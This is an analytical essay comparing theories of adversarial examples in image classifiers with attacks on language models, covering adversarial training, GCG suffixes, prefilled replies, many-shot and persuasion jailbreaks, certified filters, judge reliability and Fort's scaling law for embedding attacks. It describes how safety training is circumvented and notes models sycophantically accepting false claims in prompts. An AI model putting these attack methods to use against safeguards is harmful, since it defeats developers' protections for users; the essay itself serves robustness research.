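# Do theories of adversarial examples in images explain attacks on language models?

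## What are the theories of adversarial examples, and what is an attack on a language model?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. The term comes from research on image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "ostrich". Changing a picture of a panda by an amount too small to see can make the network return a different label, and researchers have proposed several theories of why this happens. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a weakness that looks similar: people can write or compute prompts that make a model produce text its developers trained it not to produce. The theories came out of work on images, and they may not explain attacks on language models, which differ from image classifiers.

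### Image classifiers

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. The small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choosing. They found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise works far less well. On handwritten digits, noise roughly sixteen times stronger than the adversarial changes left the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified half of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial ones.

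The definition now in common use, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give it, has two conditions. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier. A change $\delta$ makes an adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and $\epsilon$ is a limit that the researcher sets. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a 256-level colour scale. Size can also be measured in other ways. All the changes within the limit form the *perturbation set*. The limit is meant to keep changes too small to see, so that a picture of a panda still shows a panda and its original label is still correct.

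A network's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. The published figures are therefore upper bounds, which a better attack can lower.

The main defence is to train the network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one objective:

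$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $S$ is the perturbation set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. $L$ is the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change to a given image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of images using the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images, and repeats.

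To attack an image, one computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues took many small steps in the direction that increases the loss, moving the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeded it. They restarted this search from up to 100,000 random points around an image and ended at nearly the same loss each time, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their trained networks were more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10.

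If the loss in this formula is low for every permitted change, no permitted attack can succeed, whatever its method. But the trainer has to define the set of permitted changes beforehand, and the search for the most damaging one has to come close to the true worst case. Both are manageable with pixels. Even so, Salvatore and colleagues judge that after more than a decade of work, networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

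### Theories of why small changes work

Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no theory of adversarial examples is generally accepted. Several could be true at once.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples arise because a network responds to small changes almost as a weighted sum would, and small changes to thousands of inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Suppose there are 3,072 inputs and the weights have an average size of 1. An attacker who moves each input by 0.01 in the direction its weight favours shifts the sum by about 31. Random changes mostly cancel out, which fits the result with noise. However, these networks are built from flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)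 reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more creases in the attack direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict version of the theory, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images. I think a looser version survives, because a function can stay nearly linear across many creases if its slope changes only slightly at each.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) starts from a mismatch between the dimensions of a classifier's input and output. A full-size picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 150,528 numbers, but the classifier sorts it into only 1,000 classes. The attacker can therefore change far more numbers than the classifier outputs, and regions of every class lie close to any given picture. Salvatore and colleagues make a related geometric argument.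 They collected images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence and found that these spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, while natural images of one class spread over roughly 20. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy fell as this spread grew. They made their images by adjusting random noise until the network was confident, so some of the spread probably comes from the noise. The count may be close to a restatement of what it is meant to explain, which is that near almost any point there is an image the network confidently calls a cat.

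Another theory is that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim that classifiers use any predictive pattern, including faint ones that people cannot see, and that an attacker can reverse these faint patterns, which they call non-robust features, with a small change. To test the claim, they altered images slightly so that a network misclassified each one, labelled each image with the wrong class the network had chosen, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, but the new network did well on ordinary test images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adversarial examples may have other causes as well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created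 Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit no such feature and come from blind spots in one particular set of weights.

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed that adversarial examples stem from a shortage of data. They proved that, for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points, a learner can classify well after a single example but needs many more to withstand small worst-case changes, whatever learning method it uses. They saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted its training images even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked new images correctly.

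The last of the older theories is that networks are not smooth enough, so a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Szegedy and colleagues suspected this from the start. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that, for a broad class of data, fitting the training examples smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. This suggests that most networks are too small to be smooth. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later theorems that extend the result to more kinds of data and training loss. A linear function can also be very steep, and in that case the smoothness theory overlaps with the theory that networks are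 too linear.

Gorton and Lewis favour a newer explanation, superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once, but the features then overlap and interfere. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, whose interference adds up on the one that matters. Gorton and Lewis found that toy networks representing 100 features with 20 units were more vulnerable when they had more superposition, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

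### Language models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Fort's models had vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens; others range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then computes with continuous quantities, as an image classifier does, but ordinary text can only supply the vectors in the table.

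The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and the central operation in each layer is attention. At every position in the text, the model takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, using weights it computes from the vectors themselves. At a pronoun, for instance, most of the weight can go to the noun it stands for. Tokens added to a prompt can enter the average at every later position, and because the weights add up to one, any weight they receive reduces the total weight on the other tokens.

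After the last layer, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive sampling, and the model has no draft of its answer apart from this text. Fort points out that one can still see the whole process as a classifier in which every possible continuation is a class. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token continuations.

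Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, some of it harmful. They then train it on example conversations and ratings of its replies to follow instructions and decline certain requests. This second stage, safety training, shifts probabilities so that a refusal becomes the likely reply to a request for, say, help with a crime. The weights that could produce the harmful reply may still be there. Many companies also put separate filters around the model, but a theory of the model's own weakness does not have to account for them.

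A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats jailbreaks and altered images in a single dissertation, as two parts of one subject. Five kinds of attack on language models matter for the comparison:

- An attacker who holds a copy of the model can skip the text and alter the embeddings directly, which allows vectors that match no token.
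- A search program can look for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens, often unreadable, that goes after the request and causes a jailbreak (GCG, from 2023, is the standard method).
- Where an attacker can write the first few words of the reply, a phrase of agreement in that place often leads the model to carry on in the same vein.
- A long prompt can hold a great many examples of an assistant complying with bad requests, and the model continues the pattern.
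- Finally, an attacker can use persuasion, in ordinary language, and give the model a reason or a role that makes the request seem acceptable.

### What a theory has to explain

Gorton and Lewis list six facts about images that any theory of adversarial examples should account for. Three of them concern training, and a list for language models can combine these into one. It also needs two new facts, for a total of six.

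1. Attacks exist at all. This fact separates the theories least, since each of them predicts it.

2. Some attacks are much harder to find than others. For images the search is cheap: Goodfellow and colleagues needed one gradient step to raise a network's error rate to 87% on a version of CIFAR-10. With language models, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, observe that recent models often resist plain harmful requests better than earlier ones did, and that optimised attacks still get through.

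3. One suffix can work on many different requests. Image attacks have a counterpart, which Goodfellow and colleagues explained by saying that the direction of the change matters more than the starting picture.

4. Some attacks transfer, meaning that an attack made on one model works on another, and many do not. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained a network on each half. Changes computed against the first network, and then enlarged somewhat, fooled the second on 43% of images. Random noise of the same strength did so on 2.7%. Without the enlargement the figure for the adversarial changes was only 5.9%.

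5. Many successful attacks are unreadable. Adversarial changes to images look like noise, and optimised suffixes often look like gibberish. Persuasive prompts are perfectly readable, though, so a theory that depends on strange inputs covers at most part of the ground.

6. Training changes the weakness without removing it. For images, adversarial training costs computing time and some ordinary accuracy, and it leaves networks whose internal units are easier for people to interpret. For language models a theory has to say why safety training can stop the plain request and fail against the same request with a suffix attached.

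## Which assumptions of the image theories hold for text?

The definition of an adversarial image depends on five assumptions: that the input is continuous, that a limit $\epsilon$ separates small changes from large ones, that the label $y$ stays correct, that every input has the same length, and that the output is one of a few classes. All five fail or hold less well for text, but the theories do not all depend on the same assumptions.

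### Continuous inputs

Pixel values are discrete, like tokens, but the 256 levels of each colour value are ordered and close together, so an attacker can follow the gradient as if they were continuous and round off at the end. Tokens have no such order. The gradient shows which way an embedding should move, but there may be no token in that direction. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) calls this a fundamental challenge for attacks on language models. GCG gets around it by using the gradient only to suggest token swaps, then running the model to see which swap helps.

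*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) estimates that GCG, an attack on language models, takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. The paper notes that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image classifier, while its reference GCG run used 513,000 model evaluations.

After the embedding table, though, the network's computation is continuous, so theories about the network itself, such as excessive linearity, lack of smoothness or superposition, can apply unchanged. They could explain why a small change to the embeddings is enough to produce a harmful reply, but they would not establish whether any actual text has those changed embeddings.

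### Perturbation sets for text

Without pixels to nudge, researchers have had to choose other sets of permitted changes. The set closest to the image case is word or token substitution. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) defines it as

$$\mathbb{B}(x)=\{\hat{x}:\hat{x}^i\in \mathbb{S}(x^i)\},$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th word and $\mathbb{S}(x^i)$ is a fixed list of words with a similar meaning. A ten-word sentence with five options per word has about 9.8 million variants. The usual measure of size is the share of words changed.

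Limiting how far each word's embedding can move comes closer still to the image definition. *InfoBERT* (2020) allows an altered sentence if each embedding $t_i$ has moved by no more than $\epsilon$ ($\|t_i-t_i'\|_2\le\epsilon$) and a person would still give the sentence the same label. The altered sentence is still made of real words. If the attacker may instead pick any vector within that distance, most of the choices match no token, but developers can then train on attacked embeddings much as Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images. The limit matters a great deal, because when Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) optimised embeddings without one in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length.

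The third family is added text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, a block of at most $d$ tokens inserted anywhere, and up to $d$ single tokens scattered through the prompt. All three leave the request intact, but the added text can be longer than the request, so defences that assume small changes do not apply.

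A limit on suffix length does help the defender in one way. Kumar and colleagues screen requests with a filter that labels them harmful or safe before they reach the model. They delete tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and run the filter on each version. If the attacker added 20 tokens or fewer, one of the versions is the original request, so 21 checks cover every possible suffix up to that length. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method is guaranteed to catch 92% of harmful prompts, the same share the filter catches with no suffix attached, and it let 97% of safe prompts through. For a block inserted somewhere in a 100-token prompt, the number of checks rises to about 2,000. For 20 scattered tokens, checking is infeasible because there are about $5\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 tokens out of 100. The guarantee also does not cover requests that the attacker has reworded.

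### Who has to be fooled

In 2018, before chatbots were common, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* which real attackers need to keep their changes invisible. They ranked attackers by how freely they can change an input. The most constrained must make changes nobody can detect, others must preserve the content or avoid looking suspicious, and the least constrained can submit anything. They argued that most research on defences assumed an attacker near the most constrained end without saying who that attacker was.

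A user who tries to jailbreak a chatbot is among the least constrained attackers. The attacker writes the prompt and reads the reply, so there is no one else to deceive, and an added suffix can be long, ugly and obvious. The prompt only has to preserve the request, because the attacker wants an answer to it. Jain and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of the change makes little sense here, because the only hard limit is the length of prompt the model accepts. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

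Appearance matters again when a third party plants the text, for example in an email that an assistant reads for its owner. The owner may also read the email, and a line of gibberish could reveal the attack. Carlini and colleagues expect stricter constraints in this setting. But these constraints limit how suspicious the text looks, not the size of the change. A fluent paragraph could escape notice when five strange tokens would not.

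Programs can also detect adversarial text, but they sometimes block ordinary users' prompts too. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Across five models, it let through at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes, but it also blocked about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% in a stricter version. Kumar and colleagues point out that later attacks get past such filters by producing natural-looking text.

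### Counting the options

The sizes of these sets differ enormously. For a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94},\qquad 20\times\log_2 50{,}000\approx 312\ \text{bits}.$$

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each can move up or down by at most 8 of the 255 steps, it has 17 options, counting no change, which gives

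$$150{,}528\times\log_2 17\approx 615{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

An attacker has about 2,000 times as many bits in the large image as in the suffix, though this is a slight overestimate because pixel values near black or white can't change as much. Even a small CIFAR-10 picture offers about 12,600 bits, 40 times as many as the suffix. To match the large image, an attacker would need to choose around 39,400 tokens freely, which is a book chapter or two but within what many current models accept.

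This count covers distinct inputs and is a poor measure of how much each one matters. Changing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel by one step has almost no effect. The count is still a problem for any theory that explains vulnerability by the number of inputs an attacker can adjust. The scaling law relating input size to output control addresses that explanation directly.

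Working suffixes can exist even if a search is unlikely to find one. If only one string in $10^{80}$ worked, there would still be $10^{14}$ working suffixes, but a random search of half a million tries would almost certainly miss them all. So when GCG succeeds, either working suffixes are much more common than that or the gradient is a good guide to them.

### Whether the right answer survives

The assumption that a small edit leaves the correct label unchanged is less reliable for text than for images, since adding the word "not" can turn a positive review into a negative one. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports research in which a significant portion of the altered texts had a different correct label or left human raters disagreeing about it. Researchers often have people check the altered texts. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used crowd workers to vet its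 altered sentences, and in *PromptRobust* (2023) at least 85% of participants found the altered prompts acceptable.

The assumption holds better for a gibberish suffix than for these careful edits. Adding 20 meaningless tokens to a request for help with a crime doesn't change what the user is asking for, so the right reply is still a refusal.

Theories of adversarial examples in images assume that the attack leaves the correct answer unchanged, but rewording a request can change it. Zaremba and colleagues had one model repeatedly rephrase harmful requests until another model answered. This succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. But the rephrasing often removed the harmful purpose and left a general question that the developer's policy allowed, so they blamed a mismatch between the automated grader and the policy. If they are right, some of these successes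 were not errors by the target model, and a theory of adversarial examples should not have to explain them.

### Inputs of any length

$x+\delta$ is undefined when an attack adds a suffix, because the original and new inputs have different lengths. One could treat the prompt as ending in blank slots that the attacker fills in, but the attacker would then choose the number of slots.

Some theories depend on the number of input dimensions, $d$. In Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, for example, $d$ affects how large a network must be to fit its data smoothly. An image classifier has a fixed $d$, but a language model's input dimension is the number of tokens times the width of an embedding, so it varies with prompt length. It is unclear which value to use in the formula, and the longest prompt the model accepts would give a very different answer from a typical one. Prompt length also measures the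 attacker's effort. When Zaremba and colleagues filled prompts with examples of wrong behaviour, their attacks succeeded more often as the number of tokens grew.

### Errors without a label

Some language tasks have a fixed set of classes, as image classification does. *PromptRobust* includes several with two to four classes, such as deciding whether a review is positive. It also includes translation and reading comprehension, which have no fixed classes. For a chatbot, there is usually more than one correct reply and more than one wrong reply.

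The usual remedy is to replace the label with a set of forbidden replies. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness as

$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\text{Risk}(a,f),$$

which is one minus the worst risk that any permitted attack $a$ produces for the model $f$, with a set of undesirable outputs defining what has gone wrong. The worst case over a set of attacks carries over from Mądry and colleagues' objective. What is new is that somebody has to define the undesirable set. Carlini and colleagues used a very crude one, counting a reply as toxic if it contained a word from a list. Because software usually picks tokens at random, they also suggest counting a prompt as a successful attack if the probability of a toxic reply exceeds some threshold.

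Sorting a language model's replies into two classes, refusals and compliance, makes the problem resemble image classification and the image theories much easier to apply. However, it treats a detailed set of instructions and a willing but nonsensical reply as the same error.

### A task with a known answer

Arithmetic avoids this problem because everyone agrees on the correct answer. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, asked models to add two numbers between 1 and 10, and inserted misleading text before the end of the question. Another language model wrote the text, usually as a readable argument for a total that was off by 1 to 10. The researchers sampled 1,000 attacks for each measurement of success against Google's PaLM 2 models, and also tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.

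All the models Freeman and colleagues tested made errors, and larger models were not clearly more robust. Getting a model to give one particular wrong total was almost as easy as getting it to make any mistake, and for one type of argument every successful attack produced exactly the intended total. The models seem to be accepting the claims in their prompts rather than getting confused. The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to repeat a user's confident mistakes.

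They then trained a PaLM 2 model on these attacks, rewarding correct totals. Without this training, the model preferred the wrong answer after only a few copies of a false equation in the prompt. With it, the switch took thousands of copies. But changing the wording at the end of the prompt could undo much of the protection, and one handwritten argument was as effective as before. Training for too long also damaged the model's ability to copy text.

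After these 2023 results, Zaremba and colleagues tested attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini using arithmetic and harder mathematics. These models reason at length before answering. With enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in most settings, but not for requests whose harmfulness was debatable. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that more reasoning makes models more vulnerable if attackers can access the reasoning steps.

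So language models have adversarial examples in a sense close to the original one, because the correct answer is known and the attack doesn't change it. But the changes to the input are not small, and the attacks work through what the text says. Scoring was also not quite trivial, because Freeman and colleagues rewarded any reply containing the right number, and some smaller models learned to list many numbers.

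### Who decides that an attack worked

For harmful requests there is no such check, so researchers use a judge, which is usually another model that reads the reply and decides whether it is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. How much it differs from the true rate depends on the judge's precision (the share of replies it flags that really are harmful) and its recall (the share of harmful replies that it flags):

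$$\text{reported rate}=\text{true rate}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would overestimate the jailbreak success rate by about 17%. Three general chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65. The model with the lowest recall would give less than a tenth of the true rate on the same replies.

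The errors also depend on the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. The judges probably do better in general, because people labelled only replies that a different judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. The paper also found that judge errors can inflate the success rates of attacks that try many times. One such attack tries up to 10,000 times per request. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for precision.

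Repeated tries raise an attack's measured success rate even with a perfect judge. An attack that works 2% of the time on each try has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, say that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. That quantity depends on the requests, the definition of success, and the attacker's resources and number of tries.

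Image error rates meet these conditions much more easily. Zaremba and colleagues cite an image classifier with 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The set of allowed perturbations is fixed and every picture has a known label, so another laboratory can run the same test on its own network. A 29% attack success rate against a chatbot would not mean that the chatbot and the classifier are equally robust. It is safer to compare patterns, such as whether the success rate rises with the size of the attack, provided that the judge, the requests and the number of tries stay the same.

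## Does the size of the attacker's input explain how much of the output can be controlled?

Researchers can compare images and text by how fast an attacker's power grows with the amount of input the attacker controls. According to the dimension-mismatch theory, image classifiers are easy to fool because their inputs have far more dimensions than their outputs. If this is right, an attacker who controls more of a language model's input should be able to dictate proportionally more of its output. Fort tested this prediction in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version as *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (2025).

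### Dimension in images

In a toy model, Salvatore and colleagues treat the images that a network classifies as a cat as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, which extends in $d$ of the $D=3{,}072$ dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. In each of the other $D-d$ dimensions the ellipsoid has no width, and a random picture misses it there by a squared distance of 1/6 on average, the same as between two random numbers from 0 to 1. When the ellipsoid has few dimensions, the total squared distance is about 500, close to the 512 between two random pictures. When it extends in every dimension, the total is about 50, which is still about 16 times the largest squared distance that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. Extra dimensions therefore help the attacker in the toy model, but it does not explain why changes as small as those in real attacks succeed.

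Other theorists have tried to prove that small changes must be enough. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly every point lies close to any region holding half of the total probability. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. It concerns a classifier that assigns less than half of all possible pictures to a given class. For a picture from that class, the classifier either gets it wrong already or has an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

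$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest probability density of the class. If the class were spread evenly over all possible pictures, $U$ would be 1, and an adversarial example within a distance of 2 would be almost certain. But photographs of cats occupy a minute part of that space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume a class of real photographs occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. $U$ then grows exponentially, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

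They also reduced the same photographs to several sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. Attacks on larger pictures needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Making a network output one particular wrong class took only modestly more distortion than making it output any wrong class, and the gap narrowed as the pictures grew. So attacks on images get easier with dimension, even though the proofs don't apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

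### The scaling law

If every possible reply counts as a class, the researcher can vary the size of a language model's output as well as its input. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^t$ replies of $t$ tokens, so specifying one takes $t\log_2 V$ bits.

Fort's attacker sets the vectors that represent $a$ of the prompt's tokens. Fort calls these vectors activations, but in the main experiments they are the token embeddings. Each vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, so the attacker controls $a\,d\,p$ bits.

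Suppose the attacker needs $\chi$ bits of input to fix one bit of output. Fort calls $\chi$ the *attack resistance*. The longest reply the attacker can dictate, $t_{\max}$, uses up all of the attacker's bits:

$$\chi\; t_{\max}\log_2 V = a\,d\,p .$$

Solving for $t_{\max}$ gives the scaling law:

$$t_{\max}=\kappa a,\qquad \kappa=\frac{d\,p}{\chi\log_2 V}.$$

The *attack multiplier* $\kappa$ is the number of reply tokens the attacker can dictate for each token whose vector they control.

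The smallest model in Pythia, a family of open research models, has $d=512$, $p=16$ and $V=50{,}304$, so one vector holds 8,192 bits and one reply token takes about 15.6 bits. If $\chi$ were 1, an attacker could dictate about 525 tokens with one vector. No attack could do better, because 8,192 bits have only $2^{8192}$ possible settings and each setting produces one reply if the model always picks its most probable token. The theory doesn't determine how far above 1 the resistance $\chi$ should be. Fort assumes it is roughly the same for every model, and the experiments can test that assumption.

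### What Fort measured

Fort attacked eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Both the prompt and the target reply were random strings of tokens. An optimiser adjusted the attacked vectors to make the target more probable, with no limit on how far the vectors could move. Fort recorded the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly and defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which this share falls to half.

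This definition of control is generous, because half of the tokens at $t_{\max}$ are wrong and the model predicts each token with the correct earlier ones already in place. A model generating text on its own would probably drift from the target after its first mistake, so the length an attacker can control exactly is shorter than $t_{\max}$. Fort did achieve exact control of ordinary text in one demonstration, where changing the vector of the first token in a short arithmetic question made the model answer with 40 tokens of a poem.

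$t_{\max}$ grew almost linearly with $a$ in most models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, one vector controlled 124 tokens and eight vectors controlled 910. The same relationship held in two variations. When one change had to work for eight different prompts and targets at once, the length fell from 124 tokens to 17, about an eighth. When the attacker could alter only a random fraction of the numbers in the vector, the length shrank in proportion. Adding tokens between the attack and the reply had little effect at first. In the 70-million-parameter model, 100 random tokens caused no visible loss, and with 2,000, one vector still controlled about eight tokens.

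| Model | Parameters | Vector size $d$ | Multiplier $\kappa$ | Resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
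| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Within the Pythia family, resistance stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows fortyfold. The number of parameters seems to matter less than the size of the vectors. TinyStories-33M and Pythia-160M have vectors of the same size and fairly similar multipliers, although Pythia-160M has about five times as many parameters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that without safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust.

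But vector size leaves a lot unexplained. The three models with $d=2{,}048$ have multipliers of 43, 78 and 128. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 are the same size in every respect listed, so the difference between them probably comes from their training. Control also didn't grow linearly for Phi-1, where four vectors controlled more than six times as many tokens as one.

### Choosing tokens instead of vectors

An attacker who can only choose tokens gets $\log_2 V$ bits from each position instead of $dp$. If resistance is the same either way, the multiplier should shrink in the same proportion:

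$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{token}}}{\kappa}=\frac{\log_2 V}{d\,p}=\frac{15.6}{8192}\approx 0.002 .$$

Fort checked this on Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of random 40-token prompts, testing the whole vocabulary one position at a time. Forcing one chosen token took about 12 replacements, two took 17, and four took 33. The weighted average is $\kappa_{\text{token}}\approx0.12$, so controlling each output token takes about eight input tokens. Dividing 0.12 by 24.2 gives a ratio of 0.005, which is 2.6 times the prediction.

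Controlling vectors was about 200 times as powerful as controlling tokens, while the theory predicted about 525 times. That is a good result for such a simple formula, but it comes from one small model and three target lengths. The search also fixed each token before moving to the next, so it could easily have missed the best combination. A better search would raise $\kappa_{\text{token}}$, which would lower the ratio and move it further from the prediction.

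Fort also reports a resistance of 8.3 to token attacks and 21.7 to vector attacks, and treats the similarity as support for the theory. The ratio of these numbers is the same factor of 2.6, so the comparison adds no new evidence. Fort suggests that models use token input more efficiently because they trained on tokens, and that they probably don't use all 16 bits of each number in a vector. If they used only about six, the prediction would be exact, but Fort did not separately measure how many bits they use.

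### A check from text compression

No paper appears to repeat Fort's experiments or directly dispute them. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a study of how much text can be compressed into one input vector. Kuratov and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a vector placed before the text until the model could reproduce the text from it. This is essentially Fort's attack, used for storage. They counted a text as stored only if the model got more than 99% of its tokens right.

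Capacity again grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B stored 512 tokens in one vector and 7,168 in sixteen. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits the vector contributed, which allows a rough estimate of resistance. For random words, the estimate is between 25 and 30 for three Pythia models and about 14.5 for each of three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Llama figures are better evidence for a constant resistance than Fort's own table. Pythia-2.8B was again an outlier, storing less than smaller models did, so its low multiplier in Fort's table is probably a real property of the model.

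The compression results also show that Fort's way of measuring the output needs correcting. Llama-3.1-8B could store 1,568 tokens from books but only 792 tokens of random words, yet the two were nearly equal in bits, at about 4,900 and 4,500. The model can already predict part of ordinary prose, so the vector only has to supply the rest. The number of bits needed to produce a target therefore depends on how improbable the target is under the model, and $t\log_2 V$ is roughly that number for a random string.

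### Small changes

A counting argument predicts a linear law, but other theories are compatible with it too. If models were vulnerable because they are too linear or not smooth enough, an attacker with more numbers to adjust would also have more control. Compression follows the same law, even though it is not an attack.

The puzzle about images was why a tiny change is enough, but Fort's attacker can make changes of any size. With unlimited changes, some control follows from the architecture alone. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for almost any setting of the weights, a GPT-style network can produce any output from some continuous input. One reason is that each layer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, then adds the result to the original vector. The layer's contribution is therefore bounded, while the original vector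 can be as large as the attacker likes. The theorem doesn't bound the size of the input needed, give an efficient way to find it, or predict Fort's finding that one vector can control a hundred tokens.

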